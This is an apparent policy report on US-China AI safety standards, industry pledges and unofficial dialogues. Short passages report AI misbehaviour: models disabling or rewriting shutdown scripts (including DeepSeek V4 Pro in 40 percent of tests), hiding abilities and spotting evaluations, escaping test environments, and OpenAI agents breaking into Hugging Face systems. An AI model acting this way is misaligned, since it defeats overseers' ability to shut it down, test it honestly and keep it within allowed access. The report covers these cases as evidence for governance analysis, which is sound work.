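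This is a clear case of a standards process changing a government's policy. The department's export control bureau, BIS, explained in *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* that American companies had to take part so that others would fully consider American proposals. Washington was protecting its own influence and had not come to share any Chinese view, but this did keep the meetings open to both sides. The exemption is for standards work, so it would probably not protect a closed exchange between laboratories about how to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

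### What the AI committee has agreed

ISO and IEC created SC 42 in 2017. It first met in Beijing in April 2018, according to ANSI's *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). An American has chaired it from the start, ANSI runs its secretariat, and a Chinese national committee mirrors its work.

By October 2024 the full ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 committee had met 14 times, about twice a year, through a trade war and successive rounds of chip controls. Few unofficial dialogues have met so regularly. Its *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records 34 resolutions from one week near Paris, unanimous unless marked otherwise. Many committee resolutions deal with routine matters such as joint working groups, which makes the unanimity less impressive.

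The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and covers how organisations manage AI. To comply, an organisation must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. China adopted the text in 2024 as the recommended national standard GB/T 45081. Companies in both countries are certified to the standard, including Anthropic, which announced its certification in January 2025.

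China could hardly have adopted this text in 2024 without the committee, so the case arguably meets the definition of transmission. But Chinese experts helped write the text, so it is better described as a norm that both sides made together. Adopting it also required little of the Chinese government, which did not have to make it compulsory.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard. It requires a company to have a process but doesn't set a technical threshold for which results are unsafe. For example, two companies might run the same 100 tests of whether a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. One might refuse to release a model that gives useful help in more than 5 tests, while the other sets its limit at 60. An auditor could certify both if they recorded their limits and results and followed their own procedures. The second company would then release a model that gave useful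 help in 50 tests, though the first would withhold it.

Rivals can agree on a management standard fairly easily because it leaves this decision to each company. Agreeing on a threshold would require a common test, and a government might then have to stop one of its own companies from releasing a valuable model.

### China's safety framework

China has also written its own guidance, and much faster. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has released a new AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. All three versions cover ordinary problems such as biased data and false answers, but their treatment of extreme risks has changed:

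| Version | Main additions | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | The first full list of risks, including help with making weapons | A future possibility, listed last among the ethical risks |
| 2.0 (2025) | Open-weight models, effects on jobs, and a system for grading risks | A new governing principle, with emergency shutdown controls |
| 3.0 (2026) | Detailed treatment of AI agents and robots | Behaviour that some models have already shown |

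None of the versions is binding, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use the latest one as a benchmark when they oversee AI products.

The first version soon led to other standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary technical standards within four months. By late 2025, some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does.

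Companies take part in this process. Version 2.0 acknowledged contributors from Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, Chinese officials described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies check the results and regulators make spot checks, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). An industry representative added that companies could write group standards that later become national ones. A foreign safety practice could therefore enter Chinese policy if a Chinese company adopted it first.

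Sheehan and Singer think TC260's frameworks are mainly for a domestic audience, although TC260 also publishes them in English, which could suggest diplomacy. They reason that the frameworks lead to Chinese standards and that TC260 released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event instead of the UN meeting a week later. They also caution that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far.

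### Did the wording come from abroad?

Some of it very probably did. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report on their most powerful models, and it defined those models partly by the dangers they might pose. Eleven months later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) described two of the same dangers in nearly the same words:

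| Biden's order | Official English text of Framework 1.0 |
|---|---|
| "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" |
| to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles |
| "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting" |
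| "a wide range of potential targets" | "a wide range of potential targets" |

The same four verbs appear in the same sequence in both texts, and the cyber danger follows the weapons danger in each. The Chinese version's English also reads as though someone had translated the American phrases into Chinese and back. To illustrate with invented numbers, if drafters would produce such a match one time in five when using the American order and one time in a hundred otherwise, a historian who was initially 30 percent confident of borrowing would become about 90 percent confident.

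The matching wording does not show that contact between experts mattered, because the order was public and a Chinese official could have copied from it without meeting an American. Unofficial talks may have helped Chinese experts decide which American ideas to take seriously, but they aren't needed to explain the match. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Framework 1.0, which contained the borrowed text, remained TC260's current version until September.

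The origins of the passages on loss of control are harder to trace. Version 1.0 warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. Western researchers had been writing about most of these dangers for years, but no single foreign text matches this passage as closely as Biden's order matches the one on weapons. Version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

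Foreign evidence probably influenced the third version more than foreign wording did. A box in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests and broke out of test environments into real computer systems. It does not name the reports, but American researchers had published much of the best-known evidence of such behaviour. In 2025, for example, the non-profit Palisade Research reported that an OpenAI model had sabotaged a script meant to shut it down.

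At least one phrase in version 3.0 appears to have originated in China. TC260 wrote that AI must always remain under human control, as President Xi Jinping had said in Shanghai two months earlier. His endorsement probably did more to make the idea important in Chinese policy than any foreign document could. The framework also describes some dangers in terms no American agency would use, such as countries using export controls to cut off others' supply of chips and software.

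On paper, China's framework gives loss of control more prominence than the nearest American equivalent. The US standards agency's July 2024 guide to generative AI risks has twelve categories, including one for information about weapons but none specifically for loss of control. China may therefore have adopted an idea from American researchers that the US government's own guidance gave less weight.

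### Are standards splitting into blocs?

On 13 July 2026, a research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies to help build a safety benchmark for large AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes tests for 31 risks in five categories. The centre will assess models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, using automated attacks alongside human oversight.

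A benchmark could supply the thresholds that management standards lack, but only if regulators set a pass mark. None of the six headings is clearly about weapons or loss of control, although some of the 31 risks may be. American government testers have focused on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Each country could end up with demanding tests that barely cover the other's main worries.

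Three days later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan, but not the United States. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) gives the organization's aim as making AI beneficial, safe and fair. The organization is not part of the United Nations system, though the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke at the launch and called it a natural development of an earlier Chinese initiative.

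The organisation could become a rival source of standards. Framework 3.0 names it as a platform for coordinating governance rules and technical standards between countries. But Xi's promises at the launch were mostly about development, including 5,000 training places and a weather-warning system for 30 countries (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), and none concerned limits on dangerous models.

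Trade law may also limit the legal weight abroad of any standards the new Shanghai organisation publishes, depending on how freely other countries can join it. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, WTO judges ruled that an agreement that countries could join only by invitation did not count as an international standardising body.

The leading American laboratories are also planning a standards authority. Neither this authority nor the Shanghai organisation requires its members to leave ISO, and several of the Shanghai organisation's founders are also ISO members. Most likely, companies everywhere will use similar terms and management systems, while each side writes its own tests and decides what counts as a failure.

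In 2025, TC260 began organising a standard for grading AI risks, which would be a useful test of this prediction. If China proposed it to SC 42, American experts could comment on each draft and vote on the result. If China took it only to the Shanghai organisation, they would probably not see it until others had settled the text.

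## Do AI industry bodies reach both American and Chinese developers, and has company practice changed?

American and Chinese experts vote on the same drafts in the AI committee of ISO and IEC. AI developers have also set up their own bodies, but these rarely include companies from both countries.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, an early industry body, in 2016 to discuss good practice with universities and campaign groups. The search company Baidu became its first Chinese member in October 2018 but let its membership lapse in 2020. The Partnership said that Baidu had cited financial pressure, which is hard to believe of a company with annual revenue of about $15 billion. Relations between Washington and Beijing were also getting worse that year, but Baidu gave no other reason for leaving. Nobody has shown that membership changed how Baidu developed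 AI.

The Frontier Model Forum is narrower. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023 for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Their founding statement welcomed other developers willing to collaborate (Anthropic, 2023), and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum's *Membership* page lists these six companies, all American, and its *Annual Report* (2025) names representatives of the same six.

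The Forum's entry criteria would exclude most Chinese companies, although it has no rule against them. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had still not published a safety framework by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades leading developers and is produced by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

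### Pledges in Seoul and Beijing

Both American and Chinese companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments presented at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Three of the twenty were Chinese: MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework sets out which severe risks the company will test for, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it will do as a model approaches that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below these thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the commitments include no inspections or penalties.

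In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed commitments written by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The Alliance is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, these pledges "largely mirror global industry promises". The companies agreed to set up safety teams, test models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about their models. They did not promise to set risk thresholds or stop if a model crossed one, which was the most demanding part of the Seoul text.

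Leading Chinese institutions then launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Its members are mainly universities and research institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes created by Britain, the United States and other governments. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that in July 2025 the Association hosted the first full session on AI safety at China's main AI conference. That month, companies also renewed the Alliance's pledges under the Association's name, in slightly expanded form, but DeepSeek did not take part.

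| Body or pledge | Members or signatories | Chinese developers | Power over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI (2016) | Companies, universities and campaign groups | Baidu, 2018 to 2020 | Publishes guidance |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Six American developers | None | Sets entry criteria and shares information |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Twenty companies | Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI | None |
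| Chinese Alliance commitments (2024) | Seventeen Chinese companies | All seventeen | Voluntary tests, with certificates |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (2025) | Chinese research institutions | Some renewed the Alliance pledges under its name | Unclear |

The Seoul commitments are therefore the only entry in the table that still includes both American and Chinese developers, but they are a list of promises with no staff or regular meetings. No entry resembles the nuclear operators' association, whose members inspect each other's plants.

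### How the Forum turned against distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. They open many accounts, send prompts chosen to draw out the model's best reasoning or programming, and train on the answers.

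In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American companies were now sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect such campaigns.

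Sharing warnings makes each company more likely to learn of a campaign against it. Suppose each of three companies has a 30 percent chance of noticing a campaign that targets all of them. If any company that notices warns the others, and their chances are independent, the probability that all three find out rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. The same arithmetic applies to warnings about a terrorist who asks several models for help with a weapon. The Forum's members had already agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

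So competitors can share sensitive information when each of them benefits. But this arrangement makes it harder for a Chinese developer to join, because it would learn how the other members detect extraction that its own engineers may be carrying out. The American companies also present distillation as a safety problem, since a copied model may gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. That worry is reasonable, but the companies would want to stop the copying even if it were safe.

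Politicians in both countries have since taken up the dispute. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes how the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, intensified the argument in Washington. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused the Americans of double standards. Separately, a Chinese national database of software flaws listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report arguing that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Its recommendations include sharing more information about such threats and making extraction costly.

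### A standards authority without a government

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were aiming for a launch in late 2026 or early 2027.

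They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The fullest account of its proposed work is *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, in which the Chinese journalist 李 summarises The Information's reporting. The authority would support testing by outsiders before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, though some planners doubt it has enough resources.

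They also have not settled who would belong. The authority would define which models are advanced enough to need assessment. The planners expected the first round to exclude Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, so they would probably be excluded too. The planners had discussed Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and several others for the senior posts, but had not approached everyone on their list. By early December 2026 the companies had not announced a launch.

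Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. A draft executive order to create one stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has yet set out the planned authority's enforcement powers.

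The comparison with FINRA fails here because an AI company could leave the new authority. Federal law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or ban them from the business. A government commission supervises FINRA, and the American nuclear operators' institute is likewise backed by the nuclear regulator.

A certificate might still matter to Chinese developers if American customers began to ask for one. The House committee reported that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but it recommended keeping those models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A Chinese company has little reason to pay for an American audit if the customers who care most about the certificate cannot buy its model.

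### What companies may share

American export controls restrict conversations with some Chinese AI companies, as they did with Huawei. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, on its Entity List in January 2025. The rules do not cover published research, so an American laboratory can publish a testing method online but may need legal advice before explaining an unpublished one to Zhipu's engineers.

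China has begun to restrict exports too. In July 2026, leaders of Chinese laboratories said they felt no government pressure to stop releasing open-weight models, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, despite press reports that Beijing might restrict exports of its best ones. By late October, Beijing had introduced AI export controls. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and tests AI models, said the controls did not mean the end of open weights.

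Competition law is a separate obstacle, even among American companies. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can usually warn each other about a new kind of attack without legal trouble, but they take a larger risk if they agree to delay their products or write a standard that smaller competitors cannot afford to meet. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit at its annual meeting. One of the steel companies argued that competition law did not apply to lobbying over a safety code. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1988 and let a verdict against the company stand.

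Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. FINRA has some protection from such charges because the government commission approves its rules, but the new authority would not. American competition agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which left companies less sure about what is allowed. The authority could reduce the risk by letting any developer join and publishing the reasons for its thresholds.

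The distillation dispute discourages even legal sharing, because companies that suspect copying will worry more about giving away an advantage when they share a safety practice. American developers already hide much of their models' step-by-step reasoning, partly to make distillation harder. Hiding it also prevents outside researchers from checking it for signs of deception. Xiao adds that Chinese and American researchers are getting fewer chances to meet, and that some fear attending could make future travel harder.

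### Who publishes a safety framework?

The Seoul deadline is a simple test because all twenty companies made the same promise. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by March 2025. Nine of the eleven American signatories had one, as did three of the six from Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. None of the three Chinese signatories had one, and AI Frontiers found in late 2025 that none of the three had fulfilled the commitments.

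If nationality made no difference, the chance that three signatories picked at random would all be among the eight without a framework would be (8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18), or about 5 percent. The pattern is probably not luck, but money may explain it better than nationality does. All three Chinese signatories were start-ups, and 01.AI had stopped training the largest models by early 2025. Inflection, a small American signatory that had lost most of its staff to Microsoft, did not publish a framework either.

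In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed Chinese research institute that had not signed the Seoul commitments, published a framework with Concordia AI. The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can release a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. If a model crosses a "yellow line", an early warning, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use it. If it crosses a "red line", the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. Evaluators judge how close a model is to these lines by asking where people will use it, who might cause harm with it, and what abilities the harm would require.

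The laboratory applied the method to models from several countries and found none over a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the tests could not rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical dangers. The method is much closer to the Seoul promise than anything in the Chinese Alliance's commitments, because it includes thresholds and a point at which to stop. But it does not bind the companies that make China's most widely used models.

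The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 compares companies more broadly. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a questionnaire:

| Developer | Country | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C |
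| Meta | United States | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F |

The American companies average about 1.8 and the Chinese ones about 0.7, but Anthropic and xAI, both American, differ by twice as much as those averages do. The scores also measure openness as much as conduct. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not return the questionnaire, so any private tests they ran could hardly have helped their grades. The institute campaigns for stronger limits on AI, which may make its graders stricter overall but would not obviously favour either country.

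The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. American companies are retreating from the core of the Seoul commitments, so a Chinese developer that copied their current frameworks would adopt a weaker norm than the one Zhipu signed in 2024.

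### Who publishes test results?

Two figures on Chinese safety testing circulated in the autumn of 2026 and seem to conflict. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wrote that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year. She credits the figure to Concordia AI, whose annual report on AI safety in China came out on 14 July. A month after Thorbecke's article, China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarised a study by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 of the models had a published safety result that the researchers could match to them, and only nine of those had one by the time of release.

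The first figure counts companies and the second counts models. A company that publishes results for one model out of a hundred counts fully towards Concordia's five but adds only one to SemiAnalysis's 31. Some of the 857 releases also date from years when few developers anywhere published such results. Developers often release one model in several sizes, and a company that publishes results only for the largest of twenty versions discloses results for 5 percent of its releases but may have covered most of the danger. The summary gives no American figure for comparison. Still, nine results at launch in more than five years is very few.

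DeepSeek took a new step in November 2026 by paying Concordia AI to test one of its models and letting the evaluators publish their findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings, and that the two sides had agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results.

The model was less capable than the best models in all five areas of dangerous ability tested, and it could not carry out a complete cyberattack on a live target by itself. But without added guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant tests, compared with 12 percent when guardrails were added. Persistent attempts to get round its safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the guardrails,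 so the worse figures matter. The evaluators also warned that the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown tests as tests, which makes both percentages less reliable.

This is a clear change of practice at a company that had received an F four months earlier, but it is only one report, by an evaluator that DeepSeek chose and paid. If the number in the model's name is its date, 13 August, the report came fifteen weeks later, too late to affect the release.

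### Where did the practices come from?

Signing the Seoul commitments seems to have led some American companies to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so the commitments cannot explain those. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published one, in xAI's case a draft, in the ten days or so before the Paris meeting, and that timing is hard to explain unless they were responding to the commitments' deadline, which was the meeting itself.

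Signing made no visible difference to company practice in China, though there are too few companies to prove much. Z.ai signed in Seoul and Alibaba did not, yet their scores in the 2026 index differ by 0.01 and neither has a framework. DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul or renew its Chinese pledge in 2025, but it is the company that commissioned an outside test.

The Shanghai framework owes more to documents that foreign companies had already published. AI Frontiers says the framework builds on "global best practices", and its thresholds follow the same logic as those in the American frameworks. The Shanghai team could have read those frameworks online, but it also knew foreign researchers personally, because Concordia AI organises many of the meetings between Chinese and Western experts. The available evidence cannot show whether the reading or the meetings mattered more. The framework could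 plausibly influence Chinese policy, since the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory leads the AI safety group at TC260, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

Peer review offers a smaller but clearer example of a Chinese company responding to a request from foreign experts. When DeepSeek submitted a paper on its R1 model to the journal *Nature*, the reviewers asked for more information, and the version published in September 2025 included more about the model's safety. However, R1 had been public for eight months by then.

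The domestic regulator is probably the main influence on most Chinese companies. The index's reviewers thought the ratings of all three Chinese developers largely reflected China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found that ten of the seventeen signatories of the Alliance's commitments had contributed to a set of state safety standards. Those standards include tests of whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. A Chinese company can therefore keep its promises to set up a safety team and test every model while spending much of the effort on political censorship.

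CAICT also runs safety tests with the Alliance. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies could register their models for testing in June and July 2026 and receive certificates. Most of CAICT's earlier reported results did not name the models, so customers could not use them to choose a safer model. Companies can satisfy their regulators without sharing results with anyone else, which may explain why so few Chinese results are public.

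American developers now face legal requirements too. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California applies the act will affect AI governance in other states and abroad. The index links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching American and European deadlines. A company that published a framework voluntarily in 2025 may be maintaining it in 2026 because the law requires it.

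European law may also have influenced the DeepSeek report. "Systemic risk" is a term from the European Union's AI Act. The Act's code of practice names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The report covers the same risks but treats biology and chemistry as separate areas. The code also generally expects outside evaluators to test the most capable models. DeepSeek may have wanted evidence for European regulators, but Concordia AI designed the tests and may have chosen the categories for its own reasons. Concordia AI was one of twenty organisations that the European AI Office selected for a 2026 workshop on what outside evaluators should have to prove. If European law did influence the report, the norm would have reached China through contact with Brussels, without the involvement of an American industry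 body.

There is little evidence that customers have changed Chinese developers' practices. Business buyers could demand test results, but they choose Chinese models mainly for their price and the freedom to modify them. Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services since September 2025, so it cannot use its terms of sale to influence them either.

Incidents have a more visible effect. In early 2026 an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly in China, and cybersecurity authorities, state media and senior officials warned about its security flaws. During a test later that year, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 李 reports that the break-in made the three American companies more anxious to set up their authority. Xiao says that a Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai helped contain it.

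Several Chinese developers became more cautious in the months that followed. By September Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and in October Concordia AI's newsletter reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had curbed its Kimi model's help with cyberattacks. American companies had already restricted access to their strongest hacking models that year, so the Chinese companies may have copied them. But President Xi Jinping called in July for AI to remain under human control, TC260 released its new framework in September, and the US government was threatening sanctions. These possible causes came so close together that their timing doesn't show which ones influenced the companies, and none of the three companies has published the internal discussions that could show this.

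## Did unofficial US-China talks on AI lead to official agreements?

American and Chinese AI developers belong to almost none of the same organisations, but experts from the two countries have held regular unofficial meetings since 2019. Their governments have done much less. They held one official meeting on AI in May 2024, agreed on a sentence about AI and nuclear weapons that November, and then held no formal talks on AI risks until September 2026. Supporters of the unofficial meetings often credit them with preparing the official ones.

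### Who has been meeting?

The longest-running channel is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. It began in October 2019 under John Allen, a retired Marine general who then ran Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. The participants discuss AI in national security, including how armed forces might use it. One American participant, R. David Edelman, has spent seven years in a dialogue of this kind, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Besides its glossary, the channel has recently worked on the risk that terrorists or criminals could misuse AI, the subject of a 2026 Brookings report.

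The International Dialogues on AI Safety mostly bring together computer scientists. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks, and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. They publish short statements that anyone can compare with later government texts:

| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
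| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers |
| Venice, September 2024 | Governments should prepare together for AI emergencies and require developers to register their models |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should show that a model is safe before deploying it, and governments should agree on limits that outsiders can verify |

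These ideas could have reached the Chinese government through Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who has taken part in the talks and chairs a committee that advises the government on AI governance. But nobody has shown that an official text in either country drew on one of the statements.

Concordia AI counts twelve unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West, some of which may include few or no Americans.

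*Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 Geopolitechs essay, describes several US-China meetings that its writer attended. Some American experts proposed working together on safety tests, standards and risk frameworks without sharing the models. Others wanted both countries to build an off switch into their most advanced systems. Chinese experts asked why the United States should lead the discussion when it had no federal AI law, and the Americans pointed to California's law and existing consumer protection rules. The writer was impressed by how well some Americans understood Chinese policy. The essay is good evidence of contact and some mutual understanding, but it gives no example of a government acting on what the experts said.

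### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The most specific claim for an unofficial AI channel comes from MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), who write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the Brookings-Tsinghua talks "helped lay the groundwork" for the government meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) credits the Geneva meeting with producing the nuclear statement later that year. If both claims are right, unofficial talks helped bring about an official agreement between the US and China.

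The evidence for each step differs:

| Step | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Experts discussed military AI from 2019 | Brookings and Tsinghua, in public |
| Their talks helped prepare the Geneva meeting | Supporters of the talks, but neither government's public account mentions them |
| The governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 | Both governments |
| The Geneva meeting led to the nuclear statement | Concordia AI, and the order of events |
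| The two presidents agreed on the statement on 16 November 2024 | Both governments |

The Geneva meeting resulted from a decision by President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping, who agreed to government talks about AI when they met in California in November 2023. Unofficial experts may still have laid groundwork by suggesting topics or telling officials what to expect from the other side, but MacCarthy and Schonander cite no document or official to confirm this.

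The Geneva meeting also makes the claim less convincing. MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting focused on military uses of AI. According to Geopolitechs, the Americans concentrated on misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their AI industry. Some Americans complained privately that the Chinese delegation consisted largely of diplomats and general policy officials, who did not seriously discuss the risks of the most advanced models. If that is right, five years of expert dialogue had not put China's experts on the subject into the official delegation.

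Six months later in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The norm did not start with the unofficial talks. The United States, Britain and France had publicly adopted it in 2022, and an American official urged China and Russia to do the same less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, also mentions a 2024 government working group on nuclear command and control. Official diplomacy alone could therefore have passed the norm to China.

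China also gave up little by agreeing. It has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and its leaders keep tight control over them, so they had no obvious wish to let a machine decide when to use them. The statement includes no inspections and does not define human control. A government could let AI analyse warnings of an attack and recommend a response, and still say that a human had made the decision.

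China did not agree immediately. Newspapers had predicted a similar pledge at the California summit in 2023, but none came. Over the following year, private talks may have reassured Chinese officials that the proposal was not a trap, though the official talks could have done this too. A Chinese paper written in 2024, before the decision, that cited the Brookings-Tsinghua discussions would be strong evidence that the private talks contributed, but no such paper is public.

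The unofficial talks probably made preparing for Geneva a little easier. They were probably not necessary for the nuclear statement, because the Americans already had the policy and were pressing China through official channels to accept it.

### Three summits in 2026

Official talks on AI then stopped. In late 2024 the United States organised a meeting of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and for most of the next year his administration's discussions with China about AI were mainly about chips and export controls.

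This changed when Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, listed the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. He said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks.

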